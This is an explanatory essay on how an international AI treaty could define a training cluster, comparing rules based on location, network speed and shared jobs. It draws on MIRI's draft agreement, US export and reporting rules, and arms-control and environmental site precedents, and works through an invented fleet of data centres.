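# How an AI treaty could define a training cluster: by place, by network or by job

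## What a limit on cluster size has to count

An AI training cluster is a group of specialised chips that work together to train a model. The largest models need tens of thousands of chips for weeks at a time, and few organisations can afford so many. Some researchers have therefore proposed that an international AI treaty should limit the size of clusters. Before an inspector can check a cluster against the limit, the treaty's drafters have to define which chips belong to the cluster. They can't rely on location alone, because two neighbouring halls of chips may never exchange data, and halls hundreds of kilometres apart can train the same model.

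Drafters have three candidate rules for what counts as one cluster. The co-location test groups chips if they are in the same place, the fabric test if a network of a stated speed connects them, and the job test if they work together on one computation. Depending on the rule, the same machines can count as one cluster, as several, or as clusters that change from day to day.

### Chips, hosts, halls and campuses

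An AI chip is a processor whose main purpose is to train or run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100, which is a graphics processing unit (GPU), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend. Since chips differ in speed, treaty drafters count them in H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100s.

Manufacturers mount several chips in one host, which is a single server or chassis. A common H100 host holds eight. Some newer systems are much bigger. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 chips in one rack, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend chips across several racks so closely that they behave much like one machine. Operators stack hosts in racks and fill a hall with rows of racks. A building has one or more halls, and a campus is a group of buildings on one site, usually sharing a power supply.

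Training happens in steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data, calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change, and exchanges the result with other chips before the next step begins. A large run repeats this many thousands of times, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for data. Operators therefore connect the hosts with a fabric, a high-speed network of cables and switches. A chip in an H100 host can send about 3,600 gigabits a second to its neighbours in the same host. It can typically send about 400 gigabits a second to chips in other hosts through its own network port, so a host's eight ports together carry about 3.2 terabits (3,200 gigabits) a second.

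A network fabric can serve one hall or connect several. Its operator can also divide it in software so that one customer's hosts cannot exchange data with another's. This division leaves the cables in place, and the operator can undo it by changing the settings.

The last piece is the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. A job is one computation that runs on a chosen set of chips. An engineer asks for, say, 4,000 chips for three days. The scheduler puts the request in a queue, waits until enough hosts are free, starts the program on all of them, and records which chips it used and when. Afterwards the chips return to the pool, and an hour later half of them may be running a model that answers users' questions while the rest run small experiments. In a rented data centre, the owner often hands a block of hosts to a tenant, which runs its own scheduler on them.

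### From chips to training compute

The size of a training run is the total number of operations that the chips perform for it:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves, often 30 to 50 per cent, because chips wait for data, memory and one another. A thousand H100s that train for ten days (864,000 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation perform 1,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 864,000 operations, or about 3.4 × 10^23.

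The formula doesn't include location. A thousand chips perform the same number of operations in one hall as they do spread across ten cities, if their utilisation is the same. Distance matters because slow links leave chips idle, which lowers utilisation.

A treaty could limit the total number of operations in a training run without limiting clusters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement that covers both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and to require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. These thresholds are low by present standards. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese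 model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

Their reason for also targeting chips is verification. Nobody outside the building can see how many operations a training run has used. Chips are physical objects, expensive and specialised, and frontier training needs thousands of them. They also come through a narrow supply chain. As MIRI's *Summary* points out, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A cluster also exists before the run begins, so an inspector who finds one that is too large can act before anyone has trained anything on it. A run crosses its limit only partway through, so somebody has to count its operations while it is under way.

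A cluster limit caps the speed of computation. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. In a year it performs about 1.2 × 10^27, which the cluster limit allows. A developer willing to wait can therefore get round a cluster limit unless the treaty also limits the total operations in a training run. A cluster limit also covers chips that never train anything, because a chip used for inference (serving a finished model to users) counts as much towards the limit as one used for training. MIRI would let such chips keep running in monitored facilities, where inspectors check what they are doing.

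### A rule for pairs, a sum and a limit

A definition of a cluster needs a rule for deciding whether two chips belong to the same cluster, a way to add up the computing power of all the chips in it, and a limit to compare with the total. The rule is the hard part, because rules based on place, network and job work differently.

Suppose three hosts, A, B and C, have eight H100s each. A and B share a building, and C is across town. Fast cables connect A to B and B to C. On Monday a job runs on A and B, and on Tuesday another runs on B and C.

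A definition by place sorts the chips into separate groups. Hosts A and B make one group of 16 chips, and host C makes a group of eight. No chip is in two groups, because if A shares a building with B, and B shares it with a fourth host, then A shares it with the fourth host too. This depends on the treaty text naming a building or a campus. Under a distance rule such as "within 500 metres", A can be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are 900 metres apart, so B could belong to two groups.

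No cable runs from host A to host C, but data can pass from A through B to C, so a rule that follows connections will put all three hosts into one group of 24 chips. Mathematicians call such a group a connected component. Each chip still belongs to exactly one group, but one new cable can merge two groups, and removing it splits them again.

Jobs overlap and change by the hour. Monday's job uses the 16 chips in hosts A and B, and Tuesday's uses the 16 in B and C. Adding the two jobs together gives 32 chips, eight more than exist, because B's chips are counted twice. Drafters of a job rule therefore have to choose between counting the largest job at any one moment and counting some total over a day or a month. They also have to decide whether jobs that share a host link all their hosts into one cluster, as cables do. If so, A and C count together even though they never worked on the same job.

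If the limit is 20 chips, the three hosts break the treaty under the network rule but comply under the place rule. They also comply under the job rule if the inspector looks at one day at a time.

### MIRI's definition and the number 16

MIRI's draft treaty uses all three tests. *Article II*, which contains the definitions, introduces the term "covered chip cluster" for a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Chips count as networked with one another if they meet any one of three conditions:

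- they are "physically co-located";
- the bandwidth between their hosts is "greater than 25 Gbit/s";
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

The conditions are joined by "or", so meeting one is enough. The section on combining the tests covers what would change if they were joined by "and". Bandwidth here means the sum over all links between distinct hosts or chassis, excluding links inside a host. Capacity means the sum of the chips' peak speeds, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. Sixteen H100s at 990 trillion operations a second each have a total capacity of 15,840 trillion operations a second.

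The drafters' examples of covered clusters include a single GB200 NVL72, a CloudMatrix 384, a pod of 32 of Google's TPUv6e chips and every supercomputer. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building also qualify, with 24 chips. Two such servers do not qualify, because they have exactly 16 chips and the text requires more than 16.

The wording covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" doesn't require the chips to be linked, so seventeen H100s in seventeen countries would count. The example of three servers "residing in the same building" suggests that the limit is meant to apply only to linked chips, but a final text would have to make this explicit.

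A cluster could exceed 16, but states would have to house every covered cluster in facilities that an international body monitors. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned, under supervision. The owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

The drafters based the figure of 16 on their limits on training runs. Monitoring begins at 10^22 operations, and training becomes illegal at 10^24. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and *Article II* counts the 8-bit operations in full. With 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation, which the drafters call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore pass the lower threshold quite easily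 but would find the upper one impractical. The drafters think training on this scale probably poses little risk, provided the treaty also restricts research into better training methods.

The drafters also wanted to leave ordinary people alone. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns, so nobody would reach the limit by accident with a few old games consoles. But small clusters are hard to find. The drafters expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to locate, and probably those with 10,000 too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. That is part of why they stopped at 16, although they allow that the limit might have to fall to eight, the number that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats as clearly safe.

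The two-year figure holds only for a cluster that works alone. Ten hidden clusters of 16 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 73 days if their owners could make them train one model at the same utilisation. So the argument for 16 depends on the rule for pairs. Those ten clusters have to count as one under the treaty, and an inspector has to be able to show that they are one. The drafters seem aware of this. Their third condition covers chips that work together at any distance and over any network, and their list of restricted research includes methods for distributed or decentralised training.

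### Government texts of 2026

MIRI's draft is a proposal from a private organisation. Several government texts from 2026 deal with advanced AI, but the published accounts of them contain no comparable definition of a cluster.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do and does not mention chips or clusters. The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits. The first, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026), is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The only numerical threshold is in the sponsors' section-by-section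 summary, which defines advanced AI systems as those trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. S. 2938, a 2025 bill in the US Congress, also uses training operations, with a threshold of 10^26.

A law that counts the operations in a training run does not need a rule for deciding whether two chips belong to the same cluster. It counts every chip that contributed to the run, wherever the chip was located, so it is in effect a job test.

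The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, covers company procedures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary two-page text with four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Nothing in that description depends on how many chips a company has or how it connects them.

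Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) records calls for a US-China agreement during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, but no agreed wording. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits to AI, and Representative Ro Khanna asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". An inspection agreement would need a definition of what to inspect, but neither appeal included one.

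An earlier bill from Sanders, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), comes closer. He introduced it in March, and it has not become law. It would stop AI data centres from being built or upgraded until Congress passes certain safeguards, so it has to define where one data centre ends and the next begins. The buildings and equipment must be on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and the same entity, or entities under common control, must own or operate them. They must also either be used to develop or run AI models at scale, or draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Twenty megawatts could power roughly 14,000 H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling.

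This is mostly a place rule, but it adds ownership as a second condition, which none of the three tests uses. The bill doesn't define "otherwise connected", which could mean connected by a road, a power line or an optical fibre. It also doesn't add up computing power, because a ban on construction doesn't need to. Older American reporting thresholds, discussed with the fabric test, do contain definitions that add it up.

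### The example fleet

An invented set of data centres allows a numerical comparison of the definitions. Every chip in it is an H100, so each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. The imaginary treaty forbids any cluster of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. This limit is 6,250 times MIRI's figure of 16 because a single hall would far exceed a limit of 16 under almost any definition, so the choice of definition would not affect the result.

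| Site | H100-equivalents | Buildings | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| North campus | 80,000 | Two halls of 40,000, 400 m apart | One fabric through both halls |
| South campus | 60,000 | 900 km from North | 2 Tbit/s of leased fibre to North |
| Rental hall | 120,000 | One building | One physical fabric, six tenants with 20,000 chips each |

The fleet has 260,000 chips. The leased fibre between North and South carries less than the 3.2 terabits a second that the ports of one eight-chip host can send.

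Two things happen during the year. In March, North and South train one model together for 21 days. With 140,000 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives

140,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 1,814,400 seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 operations.

That is about ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. MIRI cites an estimate that only about 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

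In June, one tenant of the rental hall takes 110,000 of the hall's chips for a week, which leaves 10,000 for the other five tenants. The owner reassigns the hosts in software, without moving any chips or laying any cable. If the tenant spends the week on one training run, again at 40 per cent utilisation, the run comes to about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The week after, each of the six tenants has 20,000 chips again.

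## Chips in one place

Under the co-location test, an inspector draws a line around a place and adds up every AI chip inside it. The chips can belong to different owners, run different programs or sit on separate networks, and they still count together. MIRI's phrase "physically co-located" doesn't specify how near two chips have to be. Drafters who want to rely on the test have to name the place, and they have at least five kinds to choose from:

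- a fixed volume, so that chips count together if a box of a stated size can enclose them;
- a room, so that chips count together if no wall separates them;
- a building;
- a campus, meaning all the buildings on one site;
- a radius, so that chips count together if they are within a stated distance of each other.

A definition that counts the chips in a single room is the easiest to evade. The owner of a hall with 120,000 chips can put up a partition, run the cables through it and declare two rooms of 60,000. Evading a definition based on buildings costs more because it takes a second building, and evading one based on campuses costs more still because a second campus needs its own land and power supply.

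Boxes and circles have no natural position. An inspector can slide one across a site and get different totals, so the treaty has to apply its limit to the largest total the shape can enclose in any position. Drafters could instead link any two halls within 500 metres of each other and count each chain of linked halls as one cluster. Twenty halls in a row, each 400 metres from the next, would then form one cluster more than seven kilometres long. Either way, the treaty has to specify which points to measure between, because two halls with 480 metres between their walls may have 600 metres between their nearest hosts.

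### The 41,600-cubic-foot supercomputer

US export law defines a supercomputer partly by its volume. The government needed a definition in October 2022, when it began to restrict exports of chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gives the definition in *Part 772*, the glossary of its regulations. A supercomputer is a computing system with a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or at least 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, inside an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

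The odd figure comes from counting racks. A note to the definition gives the example of a rack that measures 4 by 4 feet on the floor and stands 6.5 feet high:

4 × 4 × 6.5 = 104 cubic feet per rack

41,600 ÷ 104 = 400 racks

400 × 16 = 6,400 square feet of floor

That is a square room 80 feet (24 metres) on each side. The envelope may include empty floor space between the racks and may span adjacent floors of a building.

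With 400 racks, each one has to supply half a petaflop to reach the 32-bit threshold. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so one eight-chip host supplies 0.54 petaflops. A room with a single H100 host in every rack is therefore a supercomputer, and operators put far more than that in a rack. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), applies the definition using Nvidia's recommendation of four eight-chip servers per rack, or 32 chips. It also includes aisles, which raise the space for each rack from 104 cubic feet to about 180 and cut the number of racks in the envelope from 400 to 231. The table applies both spacings to H100 racks and to the 72-chip GB200 NVL72, whose chips each perform as well as about 2.5 H100s at 16-bit precision.

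| Racks in 41,600 cubic feet | H100s, at 32 per rack | GB200 chips, at 72 per rack | H100-equivalents in the GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, without aisles | 12,800 | 28,800 | 72,000 |
| 231, with aisles | about 7,400 | about 16,600 | about 42,000 |

IFP looked at the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth, or about 1.3 million chips. IFP calculated that some 2,700 H20s reach 200 petaflops. They fill 85 racks and take up about 15,300 cubic feet including aisles, little more than a third of the envelope. To stay below the threshold, the three companies would have had to split their order into at least 494 clusters, which IFP thought unlikely because large clusters are more efficient. IFP soon added an editor's note saying Nvidia had disclosed that the government had told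 it the exports broke the supercomputer restrictions.

IFP's count depends on what "32-bit" means. Its figure of 2,700 uses the H20's speed in TF32, a format that Nvidia's chips use as a faster substitute for full 32-bit numbers. At the full 32-bit speed, which IFP also lists, the threshold is about 4,500 chips. Those would still fit in the envelope, so the H20 result holds. The gap is much wider for H100s, with a threshold of about 400 chips at the TF32 speed and about 3,000 at the full 32-bit speed. IFP also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether cooling equipment belongs inside the envelope and how much floor space an inspector may reasonably include.

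Operators can also avoid the threshold by spacing their racks farther apart. In IFP's layout, each rack occupies about 26 square feet of floor, including its share of the aisles. If a company gave each H20 rack about 71 square feet, no compact box of 41,600 cubic feet would contain 200 petaflops. On this reading, the company could then legally house the whole order of 1.3 million chips in about 3 million square feet of halls. The longer cables would be inconvenient, but the chips could still work together.

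BIS partly addresses this with the word "system", which its glossary defines as a combination of equipment, parts or software that operates together to perform a function. Two unrelated computers that fit within the specified volume are therefore not obviously a supercomputer. The volume determines how densely the computing power must be packed, but officials still need evidence about networks or jobs to establish that the machines work as one.

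### A campus without significant separation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, counts GPUs as a cluster if they are "on a continuous campus without significant physical separation". Since 2024 its dataset has included only clusters with at least the computing power of 1,000 H100s. For most earlier years the minimum was 1 per cent of the largest known cluster at the time.

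This is a campus rule with no distance limit. The researchers have to judge whether a road, a river or 400 metres of grass is a significant separation. That is acceptable for studying trends, since one doubtful entry among nearly 500 barely changes the result. But a government deciding whether a company may switch on its second hall can't wait until the hall is built to make that judgement.

The dataset also has a stricter field called "Single cluster?". Epoch AI enters "yes" if a source clearly implies one system on a continuous campus, joined by a high-bandwidth fabric, and nothing suggests otherwise. The main analysis in the original paper used only the entries marked "yes", so it combined place with network and left out the uncertain cases. Treaty drafters can't leave cases out, because every hall is either over the limit or not. They need a default for the uncertain ones.

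Anyone borrowing such figures also needs to check how the unit is calculated. Epoch AI divides each cluster's highest speed at 32-, 16- or 8-bit precision by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is about twice its 16-bit speed. A chip that is no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit precision therefore counts as about half as many H100-equivalents as it would if both chips were compared at 16-bit.

### Chemical plants and nuclear sites

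Arms-control negotiators have had to define the boundaries of a site before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, provides for inspections of ordinary chemical factories to check that nobody is making them. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three levels of facility, each contained in the next. A unit is the set of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a relatively self-contained area, structure or building with one or more units. A plant site is a "local integration" of one or more plants "under one operational control", together with shared facilities such as offices, laboratories, utilities and warehouses.

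An AI treaty could use hosts, halls and campuses in the same way, with a limit on the campus and a declared total for each hall. The convention gives no distance for "local", so the boundaries of a site depend largely on the condition about control. If three companies run plants behind one fence, they have three plant sites. If they also share a power station, the text doesn't specify whose site it belongs to. It would be similarly unclear whose campus includes a network switch that serves several companies' chips.

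The convention defines a site separately from the area that inspectors may enter. When one state demands a short-notice inspection of another, it specifies a perimeter by coordinates or on a map. The inspected state can propose a different one, and it negotiates the final perimeter with the inspection team. An AI treaty could likewise let the inspectors' perimeter take in a whole business park, even if the limit applied to each campus separately, so that a dispute about where a cluster ends wouldn't keep them out of adjacent buildings.

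Before 1991, nuclear inspectors visited declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq carried out undeclared nuclear work in other buildings of the same complex. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded with a broader model agreement, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), which covers whole sites. A state has to supply a map of each site and a general description of every building on it, and update both by 15 May each year. Inspectors can ask to enter any place on the site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for certain other inspections.

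But the state draws the boundary, and a government that wants fewer surprise visits has a reason to draw it tightly. The protocol contains two safeguards against this. The site has to include nearby installations that provide essential services, such as waste treatment. The IAEA can also ask about a location outside the boundary if it thinks the activities there might be functionally related to those on the site. The state then has to make "every reasonable effort" to describe what happens there and who is doing it.

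Suppose a government declared only one of the two halls on the example fleet's North campus. Under a similar provision, inspectors could ask who runs the other hall, 400 metres away, and what it is for. A truthful answer would mention the network fabric that joins the two halls. Inspectors would thus correct a boundary based on place by asking what the buildings do together.

Declarations also have to be precise enough for inspectors to compare locations. The IAEA guidelines require a separate declaration for each site. For research locations, they require addresses exact enough to show where each one lies in relation to the others, with coordinates if there is any doubt. An AI treaty would need at least that much precision, since its inspectors would be measuring the gaps between halls.

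### What "adjacent" means, and the one-mile rule

American regulators have argued for decades over such gaps, in fields where a company pays more if officials treat its buildings as one.

US export rules for chip factories originally treated each building separately. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) explained that if a company made advanced chips in one building and older ones in another on the same campus, the buildings were two facilities, because the regulations defined a facility as a building or outdoor area. Exporters still had to ensure that their goods reached only the unrestricted building. But if a bridge or corridor joins the buildings, people can carry equipment and half-finished chips between them. BIS closed part of this gap in December 2024. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024),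 exporters must now treat a building as part of the same facility if it is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, unless BIS issues an opinion that resolves the matter. This puts the burden of proof on the exporter, which is a useful default when an inspector can see a connection but not what passes through it.

US air-pollution law uses a looser phrase, "contiguous or adjacent". A source of pollution needs a stricter permit once its yearly emissions pass a threshold, often 100 tons, so owners prefer to have several small sources. The federal permit regulations add up the emissions from all activities that belong to the same industrial group, are on contiguous or adjacent properties and are under common control. Contiguous properties touch, but the regulations set no maximum distance between adjacent ones.

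The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often asked whether two operations depended on each other. It used that reasoning against Summit Petroleum, which owned a gas-processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells spread over the surrounding 43 square miles. The plant was just under the threshold unless its wells were counted too. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's approach, ruling that "adjacent" refers to physical distance and that a working relationship can't make distant wells adjacent. The EPA tried to confine the ruling to the states under that court, but another appeals court stopped it in 2014. In 2016 the agency adopted a rule for the oil and gas industry that counts sites together if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment.

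Treaty drafters could easily repeat the EPA's mistake. If a treaty groups chips on "adjacent" sites, and its inspectors later argue that two distant halls are adjacent because they train the same model, the operator can reply, as Summit did, that "adjacent" means physically close. The words "otherwise connected" in Sanders's data-centre moratorium bill may avoid the problem, though the bill leaves them undefined.

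US energy law first used a fixed distance to decide whether power plants shared a site. Under a 1978 statute, utilities have to buy electricity from small renewable power plants. A plant counts as small if its capacity, combined with that of other facilities "located at the same site", is no more than 80 megawatts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decided that two facilities were on the same site if they were within one mile of each other, used the same energy source and had the same owner. Developers could check this with a map, but they could also split a 160-megawatt wind farm into two halves slightly more than a mile apart. Each half then qualified as small, even if a utility objected and showed that the halves were really one project.

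FERC revised the rule in 2020. Commonly owned plants with the same energy source still always count together if they are within a mile of each other, and they always count separately if they are ten miles or more apart. Between those distances, FERC presumes they are separate, but an opponent can try to prove otherwise with evidence such as shared roads, a shared grid connection, joint financing or a single operator. An appeals court upheld the new site rule in 2023.

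The middle zone would suit an AI treaty well. A developer who put a new hall two kilometres from the old one would escape the automatic rule, but inspectors could still present a fibre route or a common control room as evidence. The outer line would be a mistake, because data centres much more than ten miles apart can train one model together, even if that distance may be reasonable proof that two wind farms are separate projects.

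### The fleet by building and by campus

Each place rule sorts the example fleet into a fixed set of clusters, to be compared with the limit of 100,000:

| Rule | North campus | South campus | Rental hall | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,600 cubic feet | at most 12,800 | at most 12,800 | at most 12,800 | none |
| Building | 40,000 and 40,000 | at most 60,000 | 120,000 | rental hall |
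| Campus | 80,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | rental hall |
| Halls linked within 500 m | 80,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | rental hall |

Nothing counts as a cluster under the volume rule, because a full box of 400 H100 racks reaches only about an eighth of the limit. The rule restricts how densely an operator can pack chips, but not how many boxes it can fill. The result also depends on the hardware, since a full box of GB200 racks holds 72,000 H100-equivalents, and racks about 40 per cent more powerful would put it over the limit.

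The building and campus rules give the same results for the current fleet, but they would allow very different growth. The campus rule would let the owner of North add only 20,000 chips, while the building rule would let it add eight halls of 100,000 chips each and extend the fabric to all of them, for a total of 880,000 chips on one network. The owner of the rental hall could comply with the building rule by moving 20,000 chips across the road and cabling them to the rest, but the campus rule would still count all 120,000 together.

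These figures stay the same all year. In March, North and South train one model on 140,000 chips, but a campus count still gives two legal clusters of 80,000 and 60,000. The count for the rental hall is 120,000 in May, when no tenant has more than 20,000 chips, and still 120,000 in June, when one tenant takes 110,000.

### Strangers added together, partners left apart

For most of the year, the test overcounts at the rental hall. It treats six unconnected tenants, each far below the limit, as one cluster that exceeds it.

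How often this happens depends on the limit. Few buildings hold 100,000 chips, so unrelated owners will rarely reach that number by accident. With MIRI's limit of 16, three university laboratories on different floors of one building would have a covered cluster if each owned one eight-chip server, and they might not know about one another.

Several of the site definitions above require common control as well as proximity, so that unrelated parties' chips are not counted together. For rented chips it is hard to say who has control, because the owner of the hall runs the building and the network while the tenants decide what to compute. The EPA faced a similar question about a Pennsylvania landfill and a neighbouring company that planned to process its gas. In 2018 it decided that control meant the power to dictate decisions affecting the other party's compliance with pollution rules, and that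 buying and selling between neighbours was not enough. By that standard the six tenants' chips would probably count as six clusters, unless the owner could tell the tenants what to run. Requiring common control also gives an operator a reason to split its chips among subsidiaries, and inspectors then have to trace ownership through company registers as well as count hosts.

The place test undercounts the March training run because it never adds North and South together. A larger radius doesn't help much. A rule that linked any chips within 900 kilometres would join North to South, but it would also add together every data centre within an area of about 2.5 million square kilometres around each hall, which is larger than Algeria. Increasing the radius links more halls that share a job only by also linking more that don't, because whether two halls share a job has little to do with the distance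 between them.

The undercount is also the error that a developer can cause on purpose. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips in one 40,000-chip hall cost about $1.25 billion, and a few extra kilometres of fibre cost very little by comparison. If the treaty set the limit at one kilometre, a developer who wanted a larger cluster would build its halls two kilometres apart.

### A count that holds for months

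The best argument for the test is that chips are slow to move. The rental hall's owner can turn six clusters into one by changing the network settings, and a scheduler can assemble a new set of chips in minutes. Moving 40,000 chips takes trucks, electricians, cooling equipment and a building with enough power. An inspector who counts the chips in a hall in January can expect the count to be roughly right in February. Annual site declarations, like those for nuclear sites, would keep the count reasonably current if operators also had to report any large delivery in between.

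But a data centre can grow quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it doubled its Colossus data centre in Memphis to 200,000 chips in about three months. A yearly inspection could have missed the whole expansion.

Large sites are also hard to hide, because satellites can photograph them and they draw a lot of power. Using only public sources, Epoch AI lists a specific location for 406 of the 482 clusters in its dataset. That share overstates how many clusters an inspector would find, since the dataset omits any cluster that nobody has mentioned in public. But the location of a known cluster is usually public before any inspection begins. These methods would not help an inspector find a few servers in an office basement.

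Defining a cluster by place also helps operators, because a company can tell from a site plan whether a new hall will be legal before building it, just as a wind developer could check FERC's original one-mile rule with a map. Inspectors need only a boundary, a list of buildings and a count of the hosts inside, so the company doesn't have to show them its customers' data, its network settings or its records of what ran when.

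The count also sets an upper limit on the size of any job that stays inside one hall, whatever the owner does with the software. For most of the year, the rental hall's 120,000 chips are far more than any one tenant has. In June, one tenant has 110,000, so the limit is close to the actual figure. An inspector who had counted the chips in January would have known that a job of that size was possible.

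## Chips on one network

Under the fabric test, two chips are in the same cluster if a fast enough network links them, even if they are on different continents. To apply the test, an inspector needs a map of the network that shows the speed of every link, and the treaty has to specify how to turn that map into a list of clusters.

### Reading a wiring map

The inspector can draw the map as a graph, in which each host is a point and a line joins any two hosts whose link is faster than the treaty's threshold. A cluster is then a host and all the others the inspector can reach from it by following lines, in any number of steps. American regulators call such machines "transitively connected".

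Suppose six hosts, A to F, each have eight H100s and are connected in a chain. The links run at 400 Gbit/s from A to B and from B to C, at 200 from C to D, at 400 from D to E, and at 50 from E to F.

| Threshold | Lines that remain | Clusters, in chips |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | five | 48 |
| 100 Gbit/s | four | 40 and 8 |
| 300 Gbit/s | three | 24, 16 and 8 |
| 500 Gbit/s | none | six of 8 |

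At a threshold of 300 Gbit/s, A and C count as one cluster because they connect through B. A and D count separately because the only route between them includes the 200 Gbit/s link, and a route is only as fast as its slowest link. If the threshold is 100 Gbit/s, the operator can exploit this rule by slowing the link between C and D to 99 Gbit/s, which cuts the largest cluster from 40 chips to 24.

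Hosts in a real hall rarely connect directly to one another. Each plugs into a switch, which connects to further layers of switches. If only hosts were points, the graph of a 40,000-chip hall would have almost no lines. Switches therefore have to be points too, with a computing power of zero. The treaty also has to specify whose switches count. If a telephone company's router is a point, an inspector can follow the lines through it to the company's other customers.

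### Too low and too high

Long-distance carriers sell connections of 100 and 400 Gbit/s as standard products, and the big cloud companies link their data centres at far higher speeds. Under MIRI's threshold of 25 Gbit/s, most large data centres would belong to one worldwide cluster if inspectors followed links through public routers. So would many universities, which often connect to their national research network at 100 Gbit/s.

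A high threshold for link speed gives manufacturers a reason to sell chips with slower links. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of fast chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the AI computing speed of its A100 and H100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS dropped the link-speed criterion a year after setting it.

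Older hardware can also fall below a high threshold without anyone trying to evade it. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on A100s with 200 Gbit/s network ports, and Huawei's Ascend 910B servers have ports of the same speed. If a treaty counted networked chips as one cluster only if each port ran faster than 300 Gbit/s, a hall with 100,000 such chips would count as 12,500 clusters of eight.

I don't think any single speed avoids both problems, because some links that carry ordinary internet traffic are also fast enough to help with training.

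### The American reporting rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), told the Commerce Department to make owners of large computing clusters report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster was reportable if its machines met all of these conditions:

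- they were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- they were transitively connected by "data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- they had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The first condition keeps the graph from spreading across the internet, because an inspector stops following links at the edge of the data centre. It also excludes training across several sites. The order used the same definition in a provision that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on such a cluster. In the example fleet, the March run on North and South uses just over 10^26 operations. But neither campus alone reaches 10^20 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a foreign customer could have rented both for that run without triggering a report.

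In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule that raised the network speed threshold to more than 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-data-centre condition (Federal Register, 2024). Owners would have had to notify BIS every quarter of clusters they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

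Without the first condition, only the proposal's undefined term "data center networking" separates a cluster's internal network from the rest of the internet. The introduction omits "data center" and refers only to "networking of over 300 Gbit/s". A company with two campuses linked by fast private fibre could reasonably have asked whether it owned one cluster or two.

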